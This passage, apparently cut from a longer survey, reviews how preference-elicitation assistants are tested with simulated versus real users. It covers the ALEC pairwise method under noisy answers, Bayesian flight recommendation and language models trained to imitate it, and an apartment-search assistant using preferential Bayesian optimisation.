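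Choosing informative questions can make errors more likely. When answers are error-free, the most informative yes/no question about the weights splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. As the assistant narrows the possibilities, the line dividing them tends to pass closer to the user's true vector, and a user whose vector lies on the line is indifferent between the two options. In the film test, users reported an exact tie on 0.6% of random questions but on 3.1% of the questions from the most accurate assistant. The difference suggests that near-ties were more common too.

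If people err mostly on close calls, as the logistic model assumes, the effect is large. A user with a sensitivity of 10 answers four questions all correctly 93% of the time if the utility gap is 0.4 on each. If the gap instead halves with each question, from 0.4 to 0.05, that falls to 39%. A deterministic user answers the hardest of these questions as reliably as the easiest, so a test with such users can't detect the problem.

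Wrong answers about options with nearly equal utility harm top-1 accuracy much more than regret. If the two options also differ clearly on the criteria, the true vector lies just outside the region the assistant keeps after a wrong answer, so the assistant can still end up with a vector close to the true one. A mistake on an easy question, such as a misclick, can lead the assistant to a distant part of the weight space and harms both measures.

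### The advantage of matching assumptions

Li, Chang and Garcia's film test also shows roughly how much an assistant gains when its assumptions fit the simulated users. During development, with users who answered by the logistic rule, the approximate assistant found the best film in 29% of runs. This rose to 42% after the researchers restricted its weights to the range from which the benchmark draws them and adjusted the temperature, which sets how much error the assistant allows for. This 13-point gain is about three times the gain from asking informative instead of random questions. A developer working with real users couldn't restrict the weights in the same way, because their range would be unknown.

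In the final test the users were deterministic, but the assistant still allowed for errors in their answers. This mismatch was mild, and its only visible effect was that the assistant repeated earlier questions on 6% of turns. If the assistant instead trusts every answer and the user makes errors, it can rule out the user's true preferences. A test with error-free users therefore penalises an assistant for allowing for errors, even though real users might make that necessary.

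Matching also complicates comparisons with language models. On the benchmark behind the film test, always recommending the best film scores 100 and choosing at random scores about 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three language models with published results, scored 84, while a Bayesian assistant that asked random questions scored 91. The comparison is rough because the prompts and settings differed, but it suggests that a Bayesian assistant, which has the correct formula for utility built in, can beat a language model without choosing its questions well. When an assistant such as Decisive outperforms general-purpose language models, its choice of questions may explain only part of the advantage.

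An assistant that extracts option scores from documents can also share its extraction errors with the simulated user. If it misreads the rent of a flat and the simulated user computes utilities from the same faulty table, both will favour the same wrong flat, and the evaluator will record a success. To catch the error, the evaluator has to give the simulated user an independently checked table.

The weighted sum is also an assumption. *GUIDE* supplements its numerical weights with rules for preferences that weights cannot express, including conditional ones. For instance, a renter might refuse any flat above the second floor unless the building has a lift. Simulated users that consist only of a preference vector have no such rules, so testing with them can't show whether an assistant would discover one. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*,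 favour methods that ask people about their priorities directly, which would also make the results easier to interpret.

Bose and colleagues reasonably argue that testing on truthful users isolates the strategy for asking questions, because differences in how talkative or cooperative users are cannot affect the result. They acknowledge that real preferences may be noisy, inconsistent or changing. But Viappiani and colleagues point out that so many factors influence real users that a study with people can test only very general hypotheses. A difference as small as one question saved in six would be hard to detect in such a study.

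The defence is strongest when the assistants differ only in how they choose questions, as in Pep's comparison of adaptive and random questions or the three film assistants that share an approximate estimate of the weights. It is weaker when a complete system is compared with a language model, because the inference and the built-in assumptions differ too. It also gives little reason to treat the number of questions as a forecast. An assistant never needs to check an answer if its users make no errors, but in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) the average number of questions grew with the noise in the simulated judgments.

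## ALEC: simulated decision makers whose answers contain errors

ALEC (Adaptive Lexicographic Elicitation of Comparisons) is a questioning method for users who make errors. Luis Ángel Calvo Pascual and Jiří Mazurek presented it in November 2026 in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*. The user compares whole options, without a table of criteria, and states a ratio, for instance that flat B is twice as good as flat A. The hidden vector therefore contains a numerical priority for each option, and the assistant has to find the option with the highest priority.

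Questions of this kind come from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a decision method from the 1970s. Its full form requires a question for every pair of options, which is 105 questions for 15 options.

### How ALEC chooses its questions

ALEC starts with a few comparisons that link all the options. It then estimates the priorities, ranks the options and asks about the first pair on its list that the user has not yet compared. The list starts with the top-ranked option against the second, then the top-ranked option against the third, and so on. ALEC recalculates the ranking after every answer, so the top-ranked option can change.

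Calvo Pascual and Mazurek illustrate the method with published comparisons of how much people drink of seven beverages. In the starting answers, people drink twice as much water as coffee and twice as much coffee as tea, which implies four times as much water as tea. ALEC then selects water and tea for direct comparison, and the answer is three. Its new estimate is 3.3, closer to the direct answer because the implied ratio of 4 contains the errors of two answers. After one more comparison, ALEC estimates the risk that another drink ranks above water at no more than 5%, down from 35% at the start. With a threshold of 10%, it can stop after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

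The precision of such an estimate follows a simple rule. If σ is the size of the error in one answer (on a log scale), then

variance of the estimated log ratio = σ² × R

R is the electrical resistance between the two options in a circuit where every comparison is a one-ohm resistor. For water and tea, R was 2 when they were linked only through coffee, and comparing them directly cut it to 2/3. No other single new question reduces R as much as a direct comparison. This justifies comparing the leader directly with a rival, but it doesn't show which rival to ask about first, so ALEC uses a rule of thumb to choose the order.

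### The error model

The simulated decision maker answers with the true ratio plus noise:

log(stated ratio) = log(true ratio) + error, where the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The tests use three noise levels. At σ = 0.15 a typical answer is off by a factor of about 1.16, at 0.3 by 1.35 and at 0.5 by 1.65. The true log-priorities are uniform between 0 and log 9, so the best option is at most nine times as good as the worst. These assumptions determine how often the user puts the wrong option first:

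| True ratio between the two options | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 26% | 38% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 0% | 0.01% | 1.4% |
| Random pair | 5% | 10% | 16% |

Like logistic users, these users err mostly on close calls, and some human evidence supports that pattern. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. On certain repeated pairs, participants departed from their own usual choice 10% to 18% of the time, and varied more on pairs they found difficult. The two higher noise levels in the ALEC tests are therefore not extreme.

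### Accuracy after a fixed number of questions

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested the methods with 7, 11 and 15 options at each noise level, using 1,000 simulated decision makers per combination. Every method had the same decision makers and started with the same comparisons, one for each option. The methods' scores differ only because the answers contain errors. Without errors, the starting comparisons would have revealed every priority exactly, and every method would have scored 100% before asking anything further.

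The table shows how often each method found the best of 15 options after 30 comparisons, including the 15 at the start.

| Choice of questions | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.2% | 61.4% | 43.8% |
| Most informative about all priorities | 77.5% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
| ALEC's list, frozen after the first ranking | 79.9% | 66.5% | 49.9% |
| Harker-log | 82.4% | 70.7% | 53.4% |
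| ALEC | 82.1% | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| All 105 comparisons | 85.5% | 76.1% | 67.5% |

Even the full set of comparisons often fails to identify the best option, because the top options are close together. The best of 15 options leads the runner-up by about 15% on average, or 0.14 on the log scale. At the highest noise level, the estimate of that lead still has a standard error of 0.18 after all 105 answers.

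With fewer than a third of the questions, ALEC comes within 3.4 points of the full set's accuracy for careful users but falls 11.5 points short for the most erratic ones. After 45 comparisons, the shortfall for the most erratic users is 2.3 points, and at the other two noise levels ALEC is about as accurate as the full set. Testing only careful users would therefore have overstated how many questions an erratic user can skip.

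Comparison with the frozen list isolates the effect of re-ranking. With 7 options, re-ranking made almost no difference. With 15 options and 30 comparisons, it added about 2 points at the two lower noise levels and 6 at the highest, but only the 6-point gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Re-ranking helped more with fewer questions, averaging a gain of 4.2 points across the three noise levels after 23 comparisons (95% interval 2.8 to 5.7).

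Harker-log is an improved version of a 1987 rule that selects the pair for which an answer would change the estimates most. It scored higher than ALEC at the two lower noise levels and lower at the highest, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

### How the prior and the goal affect the result

Re-ranking stopped helping when Calvo Pascual and Mazurek drew the priorities from a flat Dirichlet distribution, the uniform prior described earlier. Applied to options instead of criteria, this prior more often produces one dominant option. With 11 options, the best typically leads the runner-up by nearly 50%, compared with about 20% under the original prior. With such a large lead, the best option is more likely to be in the right place in the first ranking, so re-ranking has less to correct.

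The evaluator's choice of prior can therefore determine whether an adaptive method appears worthwhile. The evidence is limited because the Dirichlet test covered only 11 options at the middle noise level. In that setting, re-ranking had added only 1.3 points after 22 comparisons under the original prior. ALEC's advantage over random questions remained after the change of prior.

Which method does better also depends on the goal. The second method in the table picks the comparison that most reduces the total uncertainty about all the priorities. It did well on measures of the whole ranking, but it was significantly worse than ALEC at finding the best of 15 options at all three noise levels, and at the middle level it did no better than random questions. It uses questions on options that have no chance of being the best. An evaluator who scored the same runs by Kendall's tau, which measures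 the whole ranking, could reach the opposite conclusion about which method to use.

When the goal is to recover the whole ranking, some findings from simulations also hold for real answers. In *An experimental approach*, Szádoczki, Bozóki and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 301 people who had compared all 15 pairs of six colours. The researchers deleted answers in every possible pattern and checked which remaining sets came closest to the result from all 15. The best patterns had also been best or second best in earlier simulations, and the recommended sequence for adding comparisons was identical. However, the patterns were fixed in advance and judged against each person's own full set of answers, so the study doesn't test whether an adaptive method such as ALEC finds a person's favourite.

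### Deciding when to stop

ALEC can also stop when the estimated risk of a costly mistake is low. A mistake counts as costly if the recommended option's priority is more than 5% below that of the best one. For each rival, ALEC calculates the probability that the rival is ahead by more than this margin, then adds up the probabilities:

risk bound = sum over rivals of P(t > (estimated log lead + 0.051) / (s × √R))

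Here t follows Student's t distribution, 0.051 is the 5% tolerance on the log scale, and s is ALEC's current estimate of the noise. ALEC stops when the bound falls to 10%, or when it has asked two additional questions per option.

The estimate s combines the contradictions among the answers with an initial guess about the noise. The guess has most influence early on, when there are few contradictions to learn from. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek recommend a guess of 0.6, which gave these results:

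| Options | σ | Additional questions (maximum) | Runs stopped by the risk bound | Costly mistakes in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.15 | 14.0 (22) | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 0.3 | 16.4 (22) | 51% | 1.8% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 18.2 (22) | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 20.2 (30) | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 0.3 | 23.7 (30) | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 26.6 (30) | 28% | 9.5% |

The rule avoided 11% to 36% of the additional questions, and the rate of costly mistakes stayed below the nominal limit of 10%. With a more optimistic guess of 0.3, ALEC stopped earlier, but at the highest noise level the rate exceeded that limit, reaching 17.1% to 17.7%.

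In separate tests with a matched model and a known noise level, the bound was cautious, so those tests alone would have made the rule look safe. The problem appeared only when the users were noisier than the assistant assumed. The recommended guess of 0.6 is higher than all three noise levels in the main tests, so the results in the table don't show what happens if real users are noisier than that guess. The low error rates also apply only to runs that the bound stopped. In the hardest setting, 72% of runs reached the maximum number of questions without meeting the 10% criterion.

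The recommended rule was significantly more accurate than asking a fixed number of questions in one of six settings, with no significant difference in the other five. The fixed number was similar to or slightly higher than the average number of questions asked under the rule. The rule's main practical benefit is that it shows the user how uncertain the recommendation is.

### Two other methods for noisy answers

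Escamocher and colleagues handle errors without estimating probabilities. Their assistant draws several thousand random preference vectors and counts how many of the user's answers each one contradicts. It keeps every vector that contradicts at most two more answers than the best-fitting one does, and stops when all the remaining vectors favour the same option.

Counting contradictions works because errors rarely support the same wrong vector many times. Suppose a wrong vector disagrees with the true one on 10 of the questions asked, and each answer is wrong with probability 0.1. The wrong vector will have on average eight more contradictions than the true one, with a standard deviation of 1.9. For the gap to be two or less, it would have to fall more than three standard deviations below its average.

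At an error rate of 10%, the counting method found the best option in 1,292 of 1,300 runs. A Bayesian method was about as accurate but slower. With six criteria, both asked about 36 questions, but the Bayesian method took 5.5 seconds per question and the counting method took 0.04 seconds. A slower version of the counting method, which looks for the question that divides the remaining vectors most evenly, needed 28 questions but took nearly five seconds for each.

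This accuracy is far above ALEC's, but these simulated users err only 10% of the time, even on near-ties. Under ALEC's error model at the highest noise level, a user is wrong 46% of the time when one option is only 5% better than the other. Escamocher and colleagues prove that their method becomes arbitrarily reliable as it tolerates more contradictions. The proof requires that errors be independent and that the error rate stay below a fixed limit under 50%, but near-ties can push the rate arbitrarily close to 50%.

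Noise in simulated answers can also affect which method a developer chooses to use with people. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of learning six criterion weights. With error-free answers, the paper's new method needed almost the same number of questions as an older one that is close to the theoretical minimum. When simulated users could err on close calls, the older method lost the most accuracy, and the new one had 30% less error.

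The researchers therefore used the new method with 26 people, who compared the outcomes of possible heart-transplant policies. They answered about 40 questions on average, similar to the number in the simulations. The learned weights predicted 80% of their clear preferences on further random questions. In about two thirds of the wrong predictions, the learned utilities differed by less than 0.1, which again suggests that people err mostly on close calls, although errors in the learned weights could produce the same pattern.

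This only partly confirms the simulations. Nobody tested the older method on people, so its weakness under noise has been shown only in simulation. The average of 40 questions also excludes the people who quit, after an average of about eight.

### Errors that do not average out

The errors in ALEC's tests are independent and unbiased, so they tend to cancel as the assistant collects more answers. More answers don't remove a consistent bias, like that of the buyer drawn to discounts. If a renter overrates one flat by 20% in every comparison because its photos are flattering, the 20% remains in the estimate however many questions the assistant asks. That is more than the average lead of the best of 15 options. The biased answers are also consistent with one another, so they don't raise ALEC's estimate of the noise, and the stopping rule would treat this renter as reliable.

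Preferences can also change during the questioning. Keswani and colleagues compared adaptive and random questions on simulated users. When only the answers were noisy, a Bayesian adaptive method predicted the users' choices better than random questioning. When each user's weights varied from one question to the next, most of that advantage disappeared. When users with ten criteria changed their weights partway through, adaptive questions sometimes did worse than random ones, because they were chosen using answers that no longer applied. In the kidney experiment, many participants' weights shifted noticeably from one day's session to the next. Moral judgements may be less stable than tastes in flats or cars, so the problem could be smaller for a shopping assistant.

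Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say that their error model omits fatigue, anchoring and order effects, among other things. They also note that their simulations "measure the number of questions but not the user's experience", and propose an experiment that compares ALEC with a fixed sequence on accuracy, time and perceived effort. ALEC tends to ask about the same leader many times in a row, which could make the questions easier, since one option stays the same, or more tedious. The simulations can't show which effect occurs because the simulated user never tires.

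## Flight recommendation: the same assistants with simulated and with real users

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek tested ALEC only on simulated users, so its lead over other methods might not hold with people. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested one set of assistants on simulated users and then on 500 people. An assistant that performs exact Bayesian inference came first with simulated users, but with people it fell behind language models that had learned to imitate it.

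### The flight task

In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three new flights and recommends one, and the user then reveals which flight he or she prefers. The assistant asks no questions, so the task measures only how well it learns from choices. (*Value of Information* (2026) describes a similar task in which the assistant can first ask a multiple-choice question.)

Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all scaled from 0 to 1. A preference vector gives each feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means the user prefers low values, such as short flights, and a positive weight means the user prefers high values. Five weights for four features make 5^4 = 625 vectors. Qiu and colleagues left out the all-zero vector, which describes a user indifferent to every feature, and turned each of the other 624 into a simulated user. Each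 simulated user always picks the flight with the highest utility and breaks ties at random.

After each round, the evaluator shows the assistant 100 new sets of three flights and counts how often it picks the user's favourite, which it would do 33% of the time by guessing.

Even an assistant that reasoned perfectly would not score 100%. Some vectors are multiples of others and always lead to the same choices, which leaves 544 distinct sets of tastes. Five choices among three flights have at most 3^5 = 243 possible outcomes, too few to distinguish all 544. The flights are also drawn at random, which means that many choices reveal little about the user's tastes. When Qiu and colleagues used more informative sets of flights, the exact Bayesian assistant became almost perfect.

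### The exact Bayesian assistant

This assistant starts with a uniform prior over the 624 vectors and updates it by the Bayesian method described earlier, but without allowing for errors. Each choice permanently removes every vector that does not rank the chosen flight first, and the remaining vectors stay equally likely. The assistant then recommends the flight with the highest utility under the average of the remaining vectors.

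A smaller version of the task, with only price and duration, has 24 possible vectors. Suppose the user picks flight 1 from this set, where 0 is the cheapest or shortest possible flight and 1 the most expensive or longest:

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Eleven of the 24 vectors rank flight 1 first. Their average weights are −0.64 for price and +0.23 for duration. The assistant now estimates that the user prefers cheaper and longer flights, so if two flights cost the same, it will recommend the longer one.

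A human travel agent would assume that the user put up with the long flight because it was cheap. The assistant doesn't, because under a uniform prior, people who enjoy long flights are as common as people who dislike them. If the prior excludes everyone who prefers longer flights, five vectors remain and the average duration weight is −0.4. The same choice then leads the assistant to recommend the faster flight.

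With the 624 simulated users, the model is matched, because the uniform prior is correct and the users' choices contain no errors. The exact assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Qiu and colleagues treat these accuracies as the best any system could achieve. That is only approximately true, because the assistant maximises expected utility while the score counts right choices. Recommending the flight most likely to be the user's favourite would score at least as well on average.

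### Training language models to imitate it

A language model reads the conversation so far and names a flight, without keeping an explicit list of vectors. Without special training, three small models barely beat guessing, and their accuracy hardly changed between the first round and the fifth. Neither 30 rounds nor a prompt to reason step by step helped one of them, Gemma 2 9B. Gemma was right only 38% of the time even when its prompt contained the exact assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, so inferring the preferences was not its only difficulty.

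Qiu and colleagues then trained the models on 6,240 example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight that the user went on to choose. In the other, it made the exact Bayesian assistant's recommendations, many of which are wrong in the early rounds. After five rounds with simulated users, the accuracies were:

| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian recommendations |
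|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Bayesian training closed 89% of the gap between untrained Gemma and the exact assistant, 86% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

Imitating imperfect guesses works better than imitating correct answers, probably because the first round contains no evidence about what the user will choose. A model trained on correct answers therefore has to predict a choice it has no information about, while the Bayesian recommendation always follows from the user's choices so far. Random mistakes do not have the same benefit. When Qiu and colleagues replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45%.

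The training examples and the test use the same 624 preference vectors, which favours the trained models. However, the training also helped on tasks that were not in the examples. On hotel recommendations, the three models trained on Bayesian flight recommendations scored 66%, 65% and 59%, compared with 37%, 41% and 36% for the untrained versions. The trained models also improved on a shopping task with real product descriptions, although the shoppers were again simulated.

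All of these models are older. Among the larger untrained models, Llama 3 70B reached 58% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%. For comparison, 720 people who played the assistant for a sample of the simulated users averaged 47%.

Later studies give only indirect evidence about current models. *BayesBench* (2026) compares seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on related tasks and finds that larger models learn better from accumulating evidence, occasionally matching the exact Bayesian answer. In one run from *Semantic Bandits* (2026), a Gemini model recommended shirts to a user in a cold climate. In its reasoning, the model ruled out a tank top because of the cold, so it never tried one, although a tank top would have scored higher than either of the shirts it tried.

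*PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes newer models, but its simulated travellers state their preferences in words. On one task, 18 of the 19 models in the main group recorded the right flight. The exception, GPT-5.5, recorded a flight before the traveller had stated any preferences and then could not change it. Following stated preferences is easier than inferring weights from choices, so these results do not show how far current models would fall short of the exact assistant on the original task.

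### The test with 500 people

In the human test, participants first rated their preferences on each of the four features, for example from "strongly prefer cheaper flights" to "strongly prefer more expensive flights". They then chose one of three flights in each of five rounds. Qiu and colleagues required at least 30 seconds of thought per choice and told participants to stay consistent with their ratings.

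The researchers recorded the participants' choices and then tested every assistant on the same recordings. This much control is usually possible only in simulation. It was possible here because the assistants ask no questions, so the evidence does not depend on which assistant is being tested. But the participants never saw a recommendation, so the test cannot show whether advice would have changed their choices.

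With real users, the exact assistant and the trained models were substantially less accurate than with simulated users. The models trained on Bayesian recommendations now beat the exact assistant. The untrained models, which had barely beaten guessing with simulated users, did well from the start but did not improve over the rounds. Bayesian training had added 31 to 39 percentage points with simulated users, but with real users it gave a clear advantage in only some model families.

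Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) summarise the work in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, written for Google Research, where most of it was done. They report the exact assistant's 81% with simulated users but not the test with real users, which gives a different picture. They also criticise untrained models for falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option, although that assumption is often right for real travellers.

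### Why the order changed

Unlike real people, the simulated users had tastes spread evenly over all possibilities, and their choices never contradicted those tastes. Qiu and colleagues changed these assumptions one at a time in further simulations.

Most participants said they preferred cheaper flights, and some preference vectors were much more common than others. When the researchers kept only the simulated users whose preference vectors matched one a participant had stated, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%. Accuracy rose because Gemma's default guesses suited more of these users. Their choices were still error-free, and Gemma was no better at learning from them. Under a uniform prior, every user who wants a cheap, short flight has a counterpart who wants an expensive, long one, so a default guess that suits one is wrong for the other.

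Default guesses work badly for people with unusual tastes. Across the simulated users, untrained Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between the user's vector and Gemma's prior, on a scale from 0 to about 2. This distance hardly affected the accuracy of the exact assistant or Bayesian-trained Gemma. An average over real users can hide the weakness because most of them have common tastes.

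The other difference was consistency, as participants' choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. If the matches are independent, an assistant that removes every preference vector a choice contradicts will still have the participant's stated vector after four choices only 13% of the time (0.6^4). If a participant's choices contradict all 624 vectors, the assistant has no estimate.

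Simulated users who make errors expose the same weakness. Qiu and colleagues had the users pick a flight other than their favourite with a fixed probability. The exact assistant was best without errors, but Bayesian-trained Gemma was more accurate at error rates between 10% and 60%. These users' tastes were still evenly spread, so Gemma must have led because it coped better with contradictory choices, not because it knew what most people want.

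In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) found that the exact assistant's accuracy fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and to 42% when three were. A random choice among three flights is right a third of the time, so three random choices include two wrong ones on average. The participants in the human test also contradicted their own ratings about twice in five rounds.

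More realistic simulations could therefore have predicted both surprising results: that untrained models would succeed, and that the exact assistant would do worse than the models trained to imitate it. But the evaluator would have needed to know which tastes are common and how often people's choices contradict their tastes, and Qiu and colleagues learned both from people.

The human test also does not show that language models are better than Bayesian inference in general, because the exact assistant reasoned correctly from two false assumptions. A Bayesian assistant that allowed for errors and started from the participants' typical tastes might have beaten every language model, but the study did not test one on people.

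The choice of prior also affected the training. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on the recommendations of Bayesian assistants with three different priors and tested it on the usual simulated users:

| Prior of the assistant that Gemma imitated | Gemma's accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 76% |
| Based on untrained Gemma's estimate of users' preferences | 71% |
| The reverse of that estimate | 66% |

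The uniform prior did best in a test where it matched the simulated users' preferences. A prior closer to real tastes might do better with people, but the researchers did not compare the three versions on real users. Even with the worst prior, training raised Gemma far above its original 37%, so most of the benefit did not depend on having the right prior.

### Which result carried over

Models trained on Bayesian recommendations consistently beat models trained on correct answers, with both real and simulated users. This comparison was better controlled than the others because the two versions of each model had the same starting point and training procedure and differed only in the recommendations they learned to imitate. Neither version contained a fixed rule that a single inconsistent choice could break.

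Tsvilodub and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original study, examined the trained models to find the source of the advantage. On simulated users, Bayesian-trained Gemma made the same recommendation as the exact assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for Gemma trained on correct answers. When its recommendation differed, it also tended to favour the exact assistant's second choice over its third more strongly than the other version did.

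The researchers then used linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to extract each version's estimates of the user's preferences. They put these estimates into the exact assistant's rule for choosing a flight. Agreement with the exact assistant rose by 2 percentage points, to 86%, for the Bayesian-trained version and by 9 points, to 78%, for Gemma trained on correct answers. The version trained on correct answers therefore had less accurate estimates of the user's preferences and also made less use of them.

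An experiment supports this account. The researchers replaced part of each model's internal activity with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for short flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same otherwise. A model that never changes its recommendation would score 50% on this test. The Bayesian-trained version scored 77% and the other 52%. The effect was weaker in Llama and almost absent in Qwen, so the account may not apply to every model.

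The reanalysis does not include human users, and it does not explain why the trained models tolerate errors. With noisy users, the probes suggested that Gemma's internal estimates were more confident than the exact assistant's, which counts against the obvious explanation that the trained models are more cautious. The probes may exaggerate this confidence because the researchers trained them on error-free data.

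The reanalysis also scores models mainly by their agreement with the exact assistant, which is a poor target when users make errors. A model that always agreed with the exact assistant would score 100% but be right only 42% of the time with users who made three random choices.

### Whether stated preferences are a fair ground truth

Consistency measures how well choices agree with a formula built from four ratings, so a score of 60% does not necessarily indicate carelessness. The formula allows only a few trade-offs between features. Prices in the task run from $100 to $1,000 and durations from 30 minutes to 20 hours. Someone who strongly prefers both cheap and short flights gets a weight of −1 on each, so the formula treats $900 as worth 19.5 hours, or about $46 an hour. For people who prefer both but feel strongly about only one, the rate is $23 or $92 an hour, so the formula cannot represent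 someone who cares about both but values an hour at $10.

The formula is even less realistic about stops. The lowest positive value it can place on avoiding one stop is $225, for someone who strongly prefers cheap flights and mildly prefers non-stop ones. If this person accepts a stop to save $180, the evaluator counts the choice as inconsistent. For departure time, participants could say that they preferred earlier or later flights, but not that they liked to leave in the middle of the day.

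People also make mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate these from faults in the formula because participants did not choose from the same set twice. In the kidney experiment described earlier, 10% to 18% of answers were inconsistent. If people are about as consistent when choosing flights, mistakes account for less than half of the 40% inconsistency. The comparison is rough because the kidney questions had two options instead of three and concerned moral judgements.

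The fairer ground truth depends on the assistant's purpose. People's choices are the right standard if the assistant should book the flight they would have booked, but their stated preferences may be better if it should protect them from choices they would regret, provided the ratings capture those preferences well enough.

Qiu and colleagues scored the assistants by both standards. When they used the ratings to work out the right answers for 100 new sets of flights, Bayesian-trained Gemma came first, so its lead over the exact assistant does not depend on treating people's choices as correct. Untrained Gemma was ahead at the start, but its accuracy fell as it saw more choices.

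About 40% of participants made choices that matched their ratings in at least four of the five rounds. All versions of Gemma and the exact assistant predicted these participants' choices better, and the benefit of Bayesian training was larger, as one would expect if inconsistent choices hide some of the benefit. But these participants may have tastes that happen to fit the formula, so the result does not show that they were more careful.

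### People acting out assigned preferences

An evaluator can also give people a preference vector and ask them to act as if it were their own. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) did this in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, with the flight game on which Qiu and colleagues based their task. They paired online workers as customer and assistant. The customer received random weights for eight features, including the airline, and was told to "pretend that these are the kinds of flights you actually like / dislike".

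Customers described in their own words the flight they wanted. In later rounds, the assistant could either book a flight or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100, and asking for another description lost 20. The workers received a bonus for their points, so customers had a reason to explain their general tastes as well as the flight they wanted at that moment.

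This set-up combines human language with an exactly known ground truth. Some customers wrote "anything but american", while others named only the price of the flight they wanted. Lin and colleagues tested three ways of inferring the weights from such messages and checked the results on 1,000 new sets of three flights:

| Evidence used | Right flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the message refers to | 52.8% |
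| Only what the message says about preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Knowing three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the others, would give 60.2%. The gap between the first row and the other two shows that the wording of a request carries information that the choice of flight does not. Simulated users who only pick a flight therefore cannot test whether an assistant uses that information.

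However, assigned preferences remove both human characteristics that changed the order in the later study. The weights are random, so an assistant gains nothing from knowing what travellers usually want. A customer may even have to ask for expensive flights with long stopovers. The customer can also read the weights on the screen, so there are no unstated or uncertain preferences to discover. Lin and colleagues made the test easier still by evaluating on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the two players had understood each other best. They left for future work people's real preferences and a prior in which most people want cheaper flights.

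## Apartment search: one method tested on two kinds of simulated user

Qiu and colleagues could check their simulated travellers against 500 real ones. An evaluator without human data can still test a method on two kinds of simulated user and see whether the conclusions agree. Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) did this in *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, with an assistant for people looking for a flat. The assistant's main new feature, a compressed description of each flat, improved the top of the ranking for one kind of simulated user and worsened it for the other.

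### How the assistant works

The assistant repeatedly shows the renter two flats and asks which is better. It chooses using preferential Bayesian optimisation, which does not assume that utility is a weighted sum. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method for finding the best option when the only evidence is which of two options a person prefers. The method estimates each flat's utility and how uncertain that estimate is, and it assumes that similar flats have similar utilities. An answer about one pair therefore also changes the estimates for similar flats, including flats the renter has never seen.

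To choose the next question, the assistant looks for the pair with the highest value of

expected value of max(utility of flat 1, utility of flat 2)

Suppose two flats each have an estimated utility of 0.6. If the estimates are certain, the better flat is also worth 0.6. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the better flat is worth 0.71 on average, because at least one of the two will probably turn out better than expected. The rule therefore favours flats that look good but are still uncertain. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023) proposed the rule in *qEUBO* and proved that it chooses the best single next question if answers contain no errors. It is designed to find the best option, not to rank all of them.

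A flat in the Madrid data has 12 features, and 25 answers cover very few of the possible combinations. Eichelbeck and colleagues therefore use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress the 12 features into six numbers and then rebuild the original description from them. This loses little information when features overlap, as floor area, rooms and bathrooms do. The assistant learns the renter's utility from the six numbers. To ask a question, it picks two points in the compressed space and converts them back into descriptions, so the renter may be comparing flats that do not exist.

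To get a starting point, the assistant makes up five comparisons and answers them itself using a set of initial weights before it asks about any pair. The weights can come from a fixed list that the researchers wrote by hand, or from a language model that interviews the renter with at most five questions.

### Profiles and personas

The first simulator uses four profiles: budget-conscious, urban commuter, noise-averse and family-friendly. Each is a list of weights, such as −0.50 for price and −0.20 for distance to the metro. Eichelbeck and colleagues add a random offset between −0.5 and 0.5 to each weight, so that users with the same profile differ. No profile weight is larger than 0.5 in magnitude, so the offsets can outweigh the profile. For instance, 30% of budget-conscious users prefer to live further from the metro.

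These users answer by the logistic rule with a sensitivity of 1, so they choose the worse flat 27% of the time when the utility gap is one unit. The assistant's error model is slightly different, but in it most mistakes also occur when two flats have similar utility, so the model nearly matches how these users behave.

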